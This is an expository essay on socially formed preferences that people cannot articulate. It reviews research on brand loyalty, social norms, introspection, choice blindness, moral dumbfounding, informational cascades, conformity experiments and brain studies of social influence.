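# How Community Norms Shape Preferences People Cannot Articulate

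## What socially formed preferences are

People learn many of their preferences from the groups they live and work in. Members of one region, profession or circle of friends tend to agree about which brand is worth the extra money or how much treatment a sick patient should get, and outsiders often disagree. Many members cannot say what standard they are applying. Economists, psychologists and philosophers study such preferences under names such as endogenous preferences and social influence. The subject now also matters to developers of AI systems, because they train those systems on records of what people chose.

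In October 2014, Bronnenberg, Dubé and Sanders ran blind taste tests in five stores of Mariano's, a Chicago-area supermarket chain, reported in *Consumer Misinformation and the Brand Premium* (2018). Each shopper compared the chain's own version of one product with the leading national brand (a sandwich cookie with Oreos, a Greek yogurt with Chobani, or an ice cream with Breyers). The national brands cost between 20% and 37% more. Before tasting, 81% of the 1,119 shoppers said the store's products were at least as good as the national ones, but only 44% expected to prefer the store's product blind. After tasting, 73% preferred it. Loyalty-card records were available for 440 of the shoppers. In the following week, the store brand's share of their purchases rose by 15 percentage points from a base of 8%, compared with people who had shopped in the same stores on the same days without tasting.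 The gain was 8 points over the rest of the month and 2 points in the months after that.

Many of these shoppers, then, had been paying extra for a product they liked less when they tasted it without the label. Flavour was not why they kept buying it, but the tasting cannot show whether the reason was advertising, what their parents kept in the fridge, a guess that the more expensive product must be better, or something else.

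The better-known but shakier version of this story concerns beer. In 1964 Allison and Uhl reported that drinkers could not tell major brands apart without labels, and concluded that marketing produced most of the differences people thought they tasted. Uhl and Mauser (1979), in *Allison and Uhl Revisited*, gave 240 students pairs of beers from a range of nine brands, first unlabelled and then labelled, and found no significant shift in which beers they preferred. That result is weak evidence alone, but the students' similarity ratings also split the beers into a lighter and a heavier group with or without labels, and only two of the nine changed groups. Those nine ranged from light lagers to ales, whereas Almenberg, Dreber and Goldstein tested three European pale lagers. Swissinfo's *For Euro pale lagers difference is in label, not taste* reported that their 138 volunteers largely failed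 to find the odd one out of three samples. A shopper can therefore be loyal to a brand she could not pick out blind, at least where the rivals are nearly identical, but this should not be assumed of every product.

### Preferences, valuations and norms

A preference is a disposition to rank or choose one option over another, whether or not the person can state it. Preferring something is different from liking it. In *Diagnosing Norms*, the first chapter of *Norms in the Wild* (2017), the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri gives the example of someone who loves chocolate ice cream but is allergic to it and therefore prefers vanilla. A valuation is a judgement of how good, fitting or valuable something is. Preferences follow from valuations and from anything else that affects the choice, such as an allergy, the price or the company one is in.

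A community is a group whose members observe, teach, approve and correct one another. It may be a region, a profession or an online forum. Its members need not live near each other, and people who move away may still belong to it. Bicchieri uses the term "reference network" for the people whose conduct and opinions count in a given decision. She mentions a Pakistani man who killed his daughter over family honour after living in Milan for twenty years. His reference network was the relatives and friends in his home village, not his Italian neighbours and co-workers.

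A social norm is a standard that people follow partly because they believe others follow it and expect it of them. In Bicchieri's more exact definition, a rule is a social norm when individuals prefer to follow it on condition that they believe most people in their reference network follow it (the empirical expectation) and most of those people think they ought to (the normative expectation). Conformity alone does not show whether a preference is conditional. If a man who always tells the truth would stop in a world where everybody lied, his preference for honesty is conditional, though he may never have noticed.

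*The Rules We Live By* (Bicchieri, 2006) gives an earlier and more formal version, which adds that people must know the rule exists and which situations it covers. It also distinguishes between whether a norm exists and whether people are following it. For example, the Ik, a starving group of hunter-gatherers described by the anthropologist Colin Turnbull, mended their leaking roofs at night so that nobody could offer help and put them in debt. An observer would have seen no one returning favours, but the Ik worked at night because of the norm of returning them.

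Plenty of shared behaviour falls short of a social norm in this sense. Bicchieri calls opening an umbrella in the rain a custom, because people expect others to do it but don't do it for that reason. A woman who wears very high heels because her circle does is following a descriptive norm, which needs only the empirical expectation, since no one will reproach her for wearing flat shoes. Queuing is a social norm, because people feel entitled to object when someone pushes in ahead of them. On this account, loyalty to Oreos is a descriptive norm at most. Someone who follows a rule out of personal conviction, and would do so whatever the neighbours did, is not following a social norm either, even if the neighbours follow the same rule for social reasons.

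### Compliance, changed belief and internalised taste

Suppose three people move to a town where everyone drinks the same expensive coffee, and all three start buying it. The first buys it because guests would find anything else odd. This is compliance, which means acting as the group expects without changing what one privately values. The second reasons that so many people are unlikely to be wrong, and her belief about the coffee's quality changes. Psychologists call this informational influence, because she treats other people's choices as evidence. The third has drunk the coffee for years and now likes it better than other coffee. He has internalised the town's taste, which means he holds it as his own.

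Their grocery receipts are identical. The differences come out only when something changes.

| | With nobody watching | After leaving the group | Given good evidence that a cheaper coffee is as good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compliance | Drops the coffee | Drops it, or takes up whatever the new group expects | Keeps buying it while the group still expects it |
| Changed belief | Keeps buying it | Keeps buying it until new evidence arrives, which may include what the new neighbours buy | Switches |
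| Internalised taste | Keeps buying it | Keeps buying it, perhaps for years | Changes little |

These predictions are for pure cases, but most people's preferences mix beliefs with settled tastes, as those of the Mariano's shoppers seem to. The tasting gave them evidence that should change a belief but not a settled taste. Their purchases changed a great deal, especially among shoppers who had preferred the store brand blind, so beliefs about quality must have strongly influenced what they bought. Most of the store brand's gain then disappeared. Bronnenberg and colleagues think the shoppers gradually forgot what they had learned. They also suggest that a single tasting may be too weak to overcome long-standing attachments to brands, which earlier research had documented in households moving between American regions. The purchase records are consistent with either explanation, or both.

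The psychologist Herbert Kelman tested a similar distinction in the 1950s, in a study he revisits in *Interests, Relationships, Identities* (Kelman, 2006). Black college freshmen heard one of four recorded interviews about the Supreme Court's 1954 decision on school segregation. One speaker came across as having control over rewards and punishments, another as attractive, another as credible, and the fourth, for comparison, as none of these. The students then gave their opinions on three questionnaires. They completed the first with the speaker on their minds and able to see their answers, the second with the speaker on their minds but unable to see them, and the third with the speaker neither on their minds nor able to see them. Students who heard the powerful speaker showed a change of opinion only when the speaker would be able to see their answers. Those who heard the attractive speaker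 showed one whenever they had the speaker in mind, and those who heard the credible speaker showed one in all three conditions.

Kelman's categories do not map neatly onto the coffee drinkers. In identification, his middle process, a person adopts a view to maintain a relationship that is part of how they see themselves, and holds it while that relationship is in mind. An emigrant who buys the coffee when homesick is identifying, while one who buys it only when old friends visit may be complying. Kelman's "internalisation" begins with a credible source, so it includes much of what the table counts as changed belief. The experiment also dealt with opinions after one recording, which are very different from tastes that build up over a decade. Its method transfers better to such tastes than its labels do, because researchers can still vary who is watching, or whether the group is in mind, and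 see which choices persist.

### Whether tastes are given

For a long time, most economists took tastes as given and did not ask where they come from. They might judge that a person was inefficient in getting what he wanted, but they regarded the wants themselves as outside their discipline. Once they had traced some behaviour to a difference in tastes, they considered it explained.

Stigler and Becker (1977), in *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*, objected to this habit, but not to make room for sociological explanations. They proposed that tastes neither change capriciously nor differ importantly between people. They compared tastes to the Rocky Mountains, which will still be there next year and "are the same to all men". Their reason was methodological. An economist who may not appeal to tastes has to keep looking for the differences in prices and incomes that explain why people behave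 differently. They granted that the thesis could not be proved directly and asked readers to judge it by the explanations it yielded.

Stigler and Becker's main example is music. They explain why people who hear good music go on to consume more of it without assuming that their taste for it grows stronger. A listener's utility is U(M, Z), where M is the amount of music appreciation she enjoys and Z is everything else. She produces M from listening time t and a stock of skill S, according to a function M(t, S). Her skill depends on her education and on how much music she has appreciated before. The cost to her of one more unit of appreciation is the value of the time it takes, minus the value of the future time it saves by adding to her skill. As S grows, an hour of listening yields more appreciation, so the cost of appreciation falls and she consumes more of it. U stays the same throughout,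 and the change in her behavior comes from her accumulated skill, which Stigler and Becker call consumption capital.

This account is ingenious and can accommodate a good deal of social influence. For example, a child who grows up among jazz musicians easily acquires jazz capital. But two people with the same U and different stocks of S will behave much as two people with different tastes would, and we still need to explain why neighbouring communities hand down different stocks. Stigler and Becker half admit this when they jokingly define the "good" music that educated people consume as "music that educated people like". Skill also seems the wrong word for disgust at a foreign dish, or for a surgeon's sense that an operation would be improper.

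In *Endogenous Preferences*, Bowles (1998) thought economics had kept Hobbes's premise that men could be considered as if they had sprung out of the earth like mushrooms, fully grown and with no dealings with each other. He defined preferences broadly as reasons for behaviour, meaning whatever about a person, apart from beliefs and abilities, accounts for what that person does in a given situation. These include tastes, values, habits, psychological dispositions and ways of framing a choice. An endogenous preference is shaped by the institutions and experiences that it is supposed to help explain or evaluate, which makes it an awkward standard for judging them.

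Bowles described five ways that markets, firms and other economic institutions might shape preferences. People may see the same set of options differently when a market presents it. Rewards can change people's motives for doing a task. Institutions determine who deals with whom and how often, which affects which norms last. The work people do every day affects their values. Institutions also change how children and newcomers learn, through schooling, child-rearing and pressure to conform. Bowles left bandwagons and keeping up with the neighbours out of the survey, so it covers only part of how communities affect preferences. He also acknowledged that few of the five had enough evidence to convince "a confirmed skeptic".

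The most useful part of Bowles's article is its test for whether an institution has changed people's preferences. An institution can change what people do just by changing their incentives, which economists can explain while assuming that tastes are fixed. Showing that a preference itself has changed requires finding its effects in situations unlike the one that produced it. Bowles cites an experiment by Breer and Locke, who gave people sets of tasks for less than four hours and then found shifts in their attitudes toward unrelated matters, including family. On this view, people mostly pick up preferences unintentionally, as they do an accent, and keep them afterwards.

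Later work has moved in Bowles's direction. Hoff and Stiglitz (2015), in *Striving for Balance in Economics*, distinguish the textbook rational actor, with "stable, coherent, and autonomous preferences", from an "enculturated actor" whose surroundings have durably shaped both what he wants and how he interprets situations. Their example is a fairly honest man who goes to work for a bank where cheating clients is normal. A reminder about honesty may still lead him to act honestly on a given day, but after long enough in the job, more and more situations lead him to cheat, and he has become a different person. Stigler and Becker could reply that he has merely learned that the bank rewards cheating, but that would not explain his behavior if he kept cheating in places where he gained nothing by it.

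### Stated and revealed preference

Researchers usually learn about preferences either by asking people to report them, which gives stated preferences, or by inferring them from people's choices, which gives revealed preferences. In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed defining preference in terms of choice, without reference to anything in the mind. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences*, most economists never fully adopted this view and continued to think of preferences as mental rankings that choices express.

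Each kind of evidence has known faults. Bicchieri notes that what people say they approve of only weakly predicts what they do, partly because other people's expectations also affect their behavior. Choices can mislead too. In *How are preferences revealed?*, Beshears, Choi and colleagues (2008) distinguish the tastes that would explain a person's observed actions from that person's actual interests, and list conditions under which the two are likely to differ. These include third-party marketing and limited personal experience, both of which are present in the cookie aisle.

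Finding out where a preference came from is a further problem, which better surveys or longer purchase histories of the same kind would not solve. All three coffee drinkers buy the coffee, and all three will tell a neighbour who asks that they prefer it. The first says so to comply, as when buying the coffee, while the other two are sincere. Under Samuelson's definition the three can't be told apart, because they make the same choices. An observer who wants to know which of them has taken over the town's taste has to see them choose again after something has changed, for example when the guests have gone home, after a blind tasting, or a few years after they have moved away.

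## Why people often cannot say what they value or why

People often cannot say why they choose something, or they give a wrong reason without realising it. Asking the three coffee drinkers why they buy the coffee would be quicker, but that only works sometimes.

Suppose a magazine editor strikes out a sentence because it is "not us". She would reject the next fifty sentences like it, and her colleagues would agree nearly every time, but she can't put into words the standard she is applying. She may also not know what caused her dislike, such as a first boss who mocked sentences of that kind. If a trainee presses her for a reason, she may say that the sentence is too long, although she approved a longer one that morning. She has come up with a plausible reason and believes it, which psychologists call confabulation.

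These failures can occur separately, and different evidence bears on each. Someone can state her standard exactly without knowing where she got it, and someone who cannot put hers into words may admit it.

### Standards without words

Michael Polanyi, a chemist who turned to philosophy, summed up tacit knowledge as "we can know more than we can tell". One of his examples is that we can pick out a friend's face in a crowd but cannot say how. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, take Polanyi to mean that people can perform skilled activities without being able to describe what they are doing, and can make fine distinctions without being able to say what they are based on. The editor makes distinctions of this kind. Polanyi also thought that an apprentice who watches a master picks up rules that the master has never stated and may not know. If so, a community can hand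 down a standard that none of its members could write out.

The economist Friedrich Hayek came to a similar view by considering language. His *Rules, Perception and Intelligibility* (1962) opens with small children, who apply rules of grammar and idiom that they know nothing about. He quotes the linguist Edward Sapir, who was struck that a child can speak the most difficult language with ease, while it takes an unusually analytical mind to define even the elements of what the child is doing. Similarly, nearly every adult English speaker would say "a lovely little old French clock" and find "a French old little lovely clock" wrong, but few could state the order that the adjectives have to follow. This order is an implicit norm, which the members of a community apply consistently but cannot state exactly in shared words.

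Hayek's definition of a rule fits such cases because it does not require people to understand the rules they follow. As Morita (森田) quotes it in *ハイエクのルール概念について* ("On Hayek's Concept of Rules"), a rule describes a regularity in what individuals do, whether or not they "know" the rule in any sense beyond normally acting on it. Morita adds that Hayek meant this to cover perceiving, judging and thinking as well as bodily movement, and that he did not always use the word consistently. The definition is so broad that it includes any regular habit, even one that no community taught. Later writers have built on the observation that people can follow rules without knowing them, including sociologists who write about habitus (lasting dispositions that people absorb from their upbringing) and AI researchers whose "theory of appropriateness" separates implicit from explicit norms.

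### Causes people do not notice

Nisbett and Wilson turned Polanyi's remark around and argued that "we sometimes tell more than we can know". They found their best-known evidence by accident, while trying unsuccessfully to influence people's judgements through the smell of garments. Posing as consumer researchers in a shop, they asked 52 passers-by which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. People chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. None of the shoppers mentioned position when asked for their reasons, and virtually all said no when asked directly whether it might have mattered.

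In another of their experiments, 81 male students memorised pairs of words and then did a word-association task. Some pairs contained hidden prompts. For example, Nisbett and Wilson expected "ocean-moon" to make students more likely to answer "Tide" when asked to name a detergent. Across eight such prompts, the share of students giving the expected answer rose from 10% to 20%. Nearly all the students could remember the word pairs, but they almost never gave them as a reason for their answers. They said that Tide was the best-known detergent, that they liked the box, or that their mother used it.

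That last answer should worry anyone who studies social influence by asking people about it. People can credit their family with a choice that something else prompted, as well as overlook influence their family did have. The answer may still have been partly true, since a student who had never heard of Tide could not have named it.

Nisbett and Wilson argued that people who report their own reasons are mostly applying general ideas about what makes people like things, rather than looking inward. The best support for this is that people who had only read a description of an experiment predicted much the same influences as the participants reported, so the participants probably didn't need any private knowledge to produce their explanations. The theory also implies that people will be right about their reasons when the real cause is both conspicuous and plausible, as when someone says he came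 indoors because it was raining. A group's slow influence on taste is seldom conspicuous, and in a community that thinks of taste as a personal matter, it may not seem plausible either.

Nisbett and Wilson listed several weaknesses in the experiments. They had picked situations in which they expected people to be wrong, although their own predictions turned out no better than the participants' reports. The shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish. The word pairs and the position of the stockings may have influenced the answers without being the main cause, in which case people who named something else were not mistaken. According to the Wikipedia article *Introspection illusion*, Wilson conceded in 2002 that the 1977 claims had gone too far.

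Philosophers still disagree about what the stocking experiment shows. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025), an article in the journal *Philosophy*, defends introspection by arguing that sceptics have mistaken what it is supposed to be about. On a view of this kind, a shopper who says that the last pair felt softer may be accurately reporting how it felt to her. She doesn't know why it felt softer, but nobody could find that out by introspection; it takes an experiment that changes the order of the stockings. This seems right as a defence of the shopper, but it is less help to a researcher who wants to know what caused a preference.

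### Reasons for choices nobody made

Another limit of the stocking experiment is that it shows only that position influenced the group. Any one shopper might have chosen the right-hand pair for exactly the reason she gave. Psychologists cited Nisbett and Wilson constantly, but Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2006) complained in *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know* that no experimental programme was continuing the earlier work.

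In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) showed each of 120 people fifteen pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair they found more attractive. After some of the choices, the experimenter handed them the photograph they had chosen and asked why they had chosen it. On three of the fifteen pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand them the photograph they had rejected instead.

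Participants noticed only 46 of the 354 swaps (13%) at the time. The figure was still no more than 26% when it included swaps they said afterwards that they had noticed. They did no better when the two faces looked very different. Johansson and colleagues call this choice blindness. Raters who did not know which explanations followed a swap found no difference between the two sets in how emotional, detailed or confident they were. Some people cited features that only the rejected face had, such as dark hair when they had chosen a blonde woman, so they cannot have been remembering the reason for their choice.

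Johansson told the British Psychological Society that interviews afterwards had ruled out the possibility that some participants noticed the swap but were too polite to mention it. The effect also extends beyond faces. In *Magic at the Marketplace*, Hall and colleagues (2010) made similar swaps with jam and tea. Tasters caught no more than a third of the swaps overall, and no more than half even when the experimenters replaced cinnamon-apple jam with bitter grapefruit.

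The experiment shows that people can explain a choice they never made as fluently as one they did, so fluency is no evidence that an explanation is true. It provides much less evidence about how often people's explanations of their real choices are false. Johansson and colleagues mention a "radical reading" in which all our reasons are invented, but their own data count against it. A few participants who were holding the wrong photograph still described the one they had chosen, for example by saying of a solemn face that they had chosen her because she smiled. Choosing between two strangers' faces also matters little to most people, and they might well notice a swap in a more important choice, such as which house to buy.

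### Moral judgements without reasons

People care about their moral judgements and can usually give reasons for them. In 2000 the psychologist Jonathan Haidt and his colleagues tested whether people would keep a judgement after an interviewer rebutted their reasons. They told 31 students at the University of Virginia a story about Julie and Mark, a brother and sister at college who decide to have sex once while on holiday. The pair use two kinds of contraception, keep it secret, and feel closer afterwards. At first, 20% of the students said this was OK. The interviewer then argued with the rest, reminding those who worried about inbreeding or emotional damage that the story excluded both. By the end, 32% said it was OK. Many of the others still insisted it was wrong but admitted they couldn't explain why. Haidt called this moral dumbfounding and took it as evidence that moral judgements come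 from quick feelings, with reasoning added afterwards.

Royzman, Kim and Leeman (2015), in *The curious tale of Julie and Mark*, suspected that the students had reasons all along and that the interviewer had talked them out of giving those reasons. They first asked 24 undergraduates to rate how believable parts of the story were, from 0 to 100. The undergraduates found it believable that the siblings would keep the secret (83 on average), but not that the relationship would be unaffected (25) or that nothing bad would come of it (20).

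Royzman and colleagues then repeated the interview with 28 other students, 21 of whom disapproved. Fifteen of the 21 eventually endorsed a statement that they had no strong reason but just felt the act was wrong. Yet all 21 also said they could not believe the act would have no bad consequences. The interviewer pointed out the inconsistency to 17 of them, and all 17 agreed they had been wrong to drop their earlier reasons. Most said they had felt pressured to drop them, or thought they were supposed to answer as if no harm could occur. In a third study, only 14 of 53 students both accepted that the act was harmless and thought that harmless violations of a norm were acceptable. Four of these 14 still disapproved of the act. After interviews, only one still disapproved and could not or would not reconcile this with his other answers.

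This counts heavily against Haidt's interpretation, but not conclusively, because a person can agree with a reason that had nothing to do with her judgement. McHugh, McGann and colleagues, in *Reasons or Rationalisations*, give the example of two friends who decide not to go swimming because it is too much effort. One then remembers that a surfing competition will make the beach crowded. The other says "Yeah exactly!", although the crowd, while a good reason to stay at home, played no part in their decision.

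McHugh and colleagues put the Julie and Mark story to 110 people online, and 20 of them (18%) were dumbfounded, saying that it was wrong but they couldn't think of a reason. When the researchers left out everyone who had endorsed a reason, as Royzman's group had done, only 14 people remained and none was dumbfounded. When they left out only those who had both endorsed a reason and volunteered it in their own words beforehand, 52 people remained and eight were dumbfounded. Endorsing a principle is also evidently a poor guide to whether someone is using it, which is a problem for Royzman's method. Of the 22 people who saw nothing wrong with what the siblings did, 12 had endorsed one of the principles that supposedly explained why others condemned it.

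Some dumbfounding therefore seems to be real, though much less common than Haidt's interviews suggested. It may also depend on the kind of act being judged. *Moral judgment as information processing*, a review of the field, notes that most of the evidence concerns disgusting acts, and that in research on harmful acts the rate of dumbfounding was as low as 19% for some principles.

McHugh, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Just wrong?*, offer an explanation that would apply to many community norms. People learn to class an act as wrong partly by repeatedly treating it as wrong with others. With most wrongs, they also hear arguments about why. But people rarely discuss taboo acts, so they learn to condemn them and feel disgust without learning any reasons. McHugh and colleagues suggest that the same could happen with non-moral judgements, whenever people form the habit of making them without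 discussing the reasons. The magazine editor may have learned her house style this way.

### When explaining a preference changes it

Asking people for their reasons can produce false ones, and it can also change the preference itself. In Wilson and Schooler's *Thinking too much* (1991), 49 college students rated brands of strawberry jam. Students who first analysed why they felt as they did agreed less with expert tasters than students who simply rated the jams. Neuroscience Marketing's *Paralysis of Analysis* reports a correlation of 0.55 between the experts' ratings and those of students who just tasted. Culture Making's *thinking too much about strawberry jam* gives 0.11 for students who explained themselves.

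Wilson, Lisle and colleagues (1993), in *Introspecting About Reasons Can Reduce Post-Choice Satisfaction*, objected that there was no clear reason why students in the jam study should agree with experts. If the two groups prefer different brands, it is hard to see what harm has been done. So they instead measured whether people stayed happy with what they had chosen.

Researchers asked 43 women at the University of Virginia to evaluate five posters. Two were paintings, by Monet and Van Gogh, and the others were humorous, such as one of a cat on a rope captioned "Gimme a Break". About half of the women first wrote down why they liked or disliked each poster, while the rest wrote about why they chose their degree subject. Each woman then privately picked a poster to take home. Of those who had not given reasons for liking or disliking the posters, 95% took one of the paintings, compared with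 64% of those who had. When a researcher phoned about three and a half weeks later, the women who had given those reasons were less satisfied with their posters on a combined measure, which included whether they had hung the poster up and how much they would sell it for.

Wilson and colleagues think the women wrote down whatever was easiest to put into words. It is easier to say what is good about a joke than what is good about a Monet. The women's written reasons were more favourable than unfavourable to the humorous posters, and their ratings followed those reasons very closely. Over the next few weeks they presumably stopped thinking about the reasons, and their usual taste returned. The ratings changed mainly among women who had taken few art courses, perhaps because the others had the vocabulary to defend what they already liked.

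A student who hung up a cat poster may instead have regretted it because of how her roommates and visitors reacted. The study can't show whether the women went back to a private taste or to what people around them thought belonged on a wall. It is also small, and it came from the same laboratory as the jam result. Wilson and colleagues do not condemn introspection in general. They note that people who concentrate on a feeling without trying to explain it do not show the same disruption, and that explaining should do little damage when the reasons are obvious, as with a can opener.

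### Drawing conclusions from a missing reason

A preference that the members of a group share but cannot explain did not necessarily come from the group. The stocking shoppers also tended to agree and could not say why, and they had not learned from their neighbours which end of a table to prefer. They were even following a rule by Hayek's definition. Grammar is different because other people correct a child who gets it wrong, whereas nobody corrects a shopper for choosing the stockings on the left. To show that people's preference is social, a researcher has to find the teaching or the correction, or show that the preference changes when the people around them change.

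A preference that someone cannot explain is not necessarily arbitrary. The students who simply tasted the jam responded to something that expert tasters also respond to, whether or not they could have named it. People can also hold firmly to a view they have stopped defending. None of the 19 students who heard Royzman's counterargument changed their verdict, although 13 of them then said they had no strong reason for it.

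Researchers can still ask people for their reasons, but it is safer to ask after people have chosen. Asking beforehand may create a preference that fades within weeks. It is also safer to leave a random part of the sample unasked, in case expecting to explain themselves affects people's later choices. The answers are worth keeping even when they are wrong about the cause, because they show what people in that community accept as a good reason for liking something.

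## How a group's valuations become a member's own

The magazine editor who rejects a sentence as "not us" could have come to share her colleagues' standard in several ways. She may have watched what senior editors accepted and assumed they knew best. Her first boss may have mocked her mistakes. She may have read so many back issues that other prose began to sound wrong, or grown up with parents who already wrote that way. She may also find it more pleasant to work with people whose taste she shares. Most preferences probably owe something to more than one of these processes, but each changes something different in a person, so they lead to different predictions about what she will like after she changes jobs.

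### Learning from what others choose

Someone who knows little about a product can learn from what other people buy. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992), in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*, worked out what happens when people do this one after another. In an informational cascade, a person does best to copy the people ahead of her, whatever her own information suggests.

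In the simplest version, people choose one after another between two options, A and B. One option is better for everybody, and at the outset each is equally likely to be that one. Each person has a private signal, such as an impression from a brief trial, and all the signals are equally reliable. Each person also sees all earlier choices, but not the signals behind them. Anyone who finds the evidence evenly balanced tosses a coin.

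Suppose signals are right 70% of the time and A is better. The first person follows her signal, so she chooses A with probability 0.7. The second person can work out her signal from her choice. If his own signal agrees with hers, he makes the same choice. If not, the two signals cancel and he tosses a coin. The probability that both choose A is therefore 0.7 × (0.7 + 0.15) = 0.595, and the probability that both choose B is 0.3 × (0.3 + 0.35) = 0.195. In the remaining 21% of cases, they choose differently.

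Suppose the third person has seen two people choose A, but her own signal favours B. Two choices of A are about 3.1 times as likely if A is better than if B is (0.595 ÷ 0.195), while her signal is only 2.3 times as likely if B is better (0.7 ÷ 0.3), so she chooses A. She would also have chosen A if her signal had favoured it, so the fourth person learns nothing from her choice. He is in the same position she was in, and so is everyone after him. If the first two people choose differently, their choices cancel out and the third person is in the same position as the first.

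Almost every line of people soon ends up in a cascade. Only 4% of lines are still not in one after four people, and 0.04% after ten. In the long run, 75.3% of lines settle on the better option (0.595 ÷ 0.79) and 24.7% on the worse one. Someone choosing alone would be right 70% of the time, so watching others adds about five percentage points. If eleven people compared their signals and went with the majority, they would be right 92% of the time.

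Bikhchandani and colleagues make a similar comparison. When people can see each other's signals, a long enough run of contrary evidence changes what everyone does, but when they see only choices, the evidence never accumulates. This is a particular problem for standards that people cannot put into words. Unless an editor can explain what bothered her about a sentence she struck out, a trainee sees her choice but not her signal, and cannot tell whether she noticed something or was copying her own boss.

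A cascade is also fragile, because it rests on very little evidence. Even after ten thousand people have chosen B, the odds in its favour are only about 3 to 1. If a magazine then publishes a test that favours A and is only as reliable as one person's private signal, the odds fall to about 1.3 to 1. The next person whose own signal favours A will choose A. Bikhchandani and colleagues think this explains why behaviour that looks firmly established can change quickly. One of their examples is unmarried couples living together, which was scandalous in the 1950s and hardly noticed in the 1980s.

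The model assumes that everyone wants the same thing, which is a reasonable simplification for a car's reliability but a poor one for music. It also assumes that people see the whole sequence of choices and reason about it perfectly. A real shopper is more likely to treat a hundred buyers as a hundred independent opinions, even though most were copying. She would be harder to dissuade than the model predicts, and a bad custom could last longer. The Music Lab experiments later examined how people follow each other's choices among real songs.

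Even without that mistake, the cascade has changed only her belief about the product, so it does not explain a taste that persists despite good evidence against that belief.

### Approval and correction

In most groups, unlike in a cascade, members care what others choose, and they show it by praising, teasing or correcting each other.

Asch (1955), in *Opinions and Social Pressure*, asked groups of college students to say aloud which of three lines was the same length as a fourth. Only one student in each group was a real subject. Asch had told the others to agree on a wrong answer in 12 of the 18 rounds. People matching the lines without this pressure made mistakes less than 1% of the time, but his 123 subjects gave the group's wrong answer 36.8% of the time. About a quarter of them never did. In further trials, a single opponent had little effect (3.6% errors), two had more (13.6%), and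 three had nearly the full effect (31.8%). Subjects with one ally who gave the right answers made only a quarter as many errors.

Subjects gave different reasons for yielding. Some quickly decided that they were wrong and the group was right, and some did not want to spoil the results. Others thought their disagreement revealed a defect in themselves, which they had to hide. All who yielded underestimated how often they had. Subjects who had an ally felt warmly towards him but denied that he was the reason they had held out. So people did not accurately report the influence of others who had been sitting a few feet away only minutes earlier.

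Asch's basic result has held up. Dolan (2023), in *Scientists revisit Solomon Asch's classic conformity experiments*, describes a recent replication in which group pressure affected political opinions as well as judgements of line length.

Asch was sceptical of earlier experiments in which people appeared to change their aesthetic preferences after hearing what a majority or an expert thought. He suspected that some of them had only given the answers they thought a good subject should give. In the same year, Deutsch and Gerard complained in *A Study of Normative and Informational Social Influences upon Individual Judgment* that researchers had carelessly used "group influence" to mean very different things. They distinguished informational influence from normative influence, the pressure to meet other people's expectations. Their subjects still yielded when they answered anonymously from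 separate cubicles, though less than when they sat face to face with the group.

According to OpenTextBC's *Influencing and Conforming*, a psychology textbook, informational influence normally leads people to accept the group's view privately. But people who conform in private haven't always accepted the group's view, as Zaki, Schirmer and Mitchell (2011) point out in *Social Influence Modulates the Neural Computation of Value*. In 1996 Bond and Smith reviewed nearly a hundred conformity studies and found that people agreed with the group as much when they answered anonymously as when they answered in public, even on line-matching tasks, where few people can have believed the wrong answer. People apparently obey some norms out of habit, or with an imagined audience in mind.

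Later experiments did find a gap between public and private answers. In *Increased Conformity to Social Hierarchy Under Public Eyes* (2021), people rated abstract images and then saw a partner's ratings. They moved more towards a higher-ranking partner's ratings when their own answers were public. *Quantifying compliance and acceptance through public and private social conformity* (Sowden, Koletsi and colleagues, 2018) found both compliance and acceptance in the same people, with more compliance when the majority was larger. An opinion that disappears when nobody is watching was therefore probably compliance, but one that remains could be compliance or acceptance.

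### Looking for the change in the brain

Neuroscientists hoped to get around this difficulty by measuring responses that people do not control. Klucharev, Hytönen and colleagues (2009), in *Reinforcement Learning Signal Predicts Social Conformity*, scanned people's brains while they rated the attractiveness of faces and learned how a group had supposedly rated the same faces. Disagreement with the group produced brain activity resembling a prediction error. In reinforcement learning, this is the difference between the reward a person or animal expects and the reward it receives, which it uses to adjust its behaviour. The larger this brain response was, the more people later moved their ratings towards the group's.

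According to *The neuroscience of social conformity*, activity rose in a region that processes conflict and fell in the nucleus accumbens, which is associated with expecting a reward. The participants seem to have reacted to disagreement much as they would to a mistake. This could explain why they changed their answers, but it doesn't show whether they came to see the faces differently.

Zaki and colleagues had fourteen young men rate 180 women's faces on a seven-point scale. After most ratings, the screen showed an average supposedly given by several hundred of their peers, but actually made up by a computer. About half an hour later, the men rated the faces again in a scanner, without seeing any peer ratings. The researchers compared only faces that the men had originally found equally attractive. The men's ratings rose by an average of 0.10 for faces that peers had supposedly rated higher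 than they had, and fell by 0.33 for faces that peers had supposedly rated lower.

The faces that peers had rated higher also produced more activity in the nucleus accumbens and the orbitofrontal cortex, two regions that respond to the value people place on things. Largely the same areas responded when the men won two dollars in a simple game. Zaki and colleagues argued that a wish to look agreeable might change what someone says but would not obviously change this activity, so the men must have privately accepted the group's view.

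That goes somewhat beyond the evidence. A man who merely remembered that everyone else admired a face might respond to it as valuable without finding it more beautiful himself. Fourteen men is also a very small sample. Zaki and colleagues discuss an experiment by Berns and others in which teenagers moved their ratings of songs towards the songs' popularity, but with no corresponding change in the brain's value regions. The activity appeared instead in areas that Berns's group linked to anxiety about rejection. However, those teenagers gave their second rating within seconds of the first, when the pressure to agree was still fresh.

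In *How the Opinion of Others Affects Our Valuation of Objects*, Campbell-Meiklejohn, Bach and colleagues (2010) told 28 adults what two "expert" reviewers thought of pieces of music. When a participant and the reviewers agreed, activity rose in a part of the brain's reward system that also responded when the participant received something valuable.

Gorin, Klucharev and colleagues (2021), in *MEG signatures of long-term effects of agreement and disagreement with the majority*, tracked the timing of brain activity more precisely. People rated how trustworthy faces looked, learned the group's ratings, and rated the faces again after half an hour. They moved towards the group in 46% of cases, repeated their first rating in 28% and moved away in 26%. Faces on which they had disagreed with the group still produced a distinctive brain response, but this response did not differ detectably between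 faces the group had rated higher and faces it had rated lower. One would expect such a difference if the men in Zaki's scanner had revalued the faces. Gorin and colleagues suggest their method may have had too little statistical power to find it.

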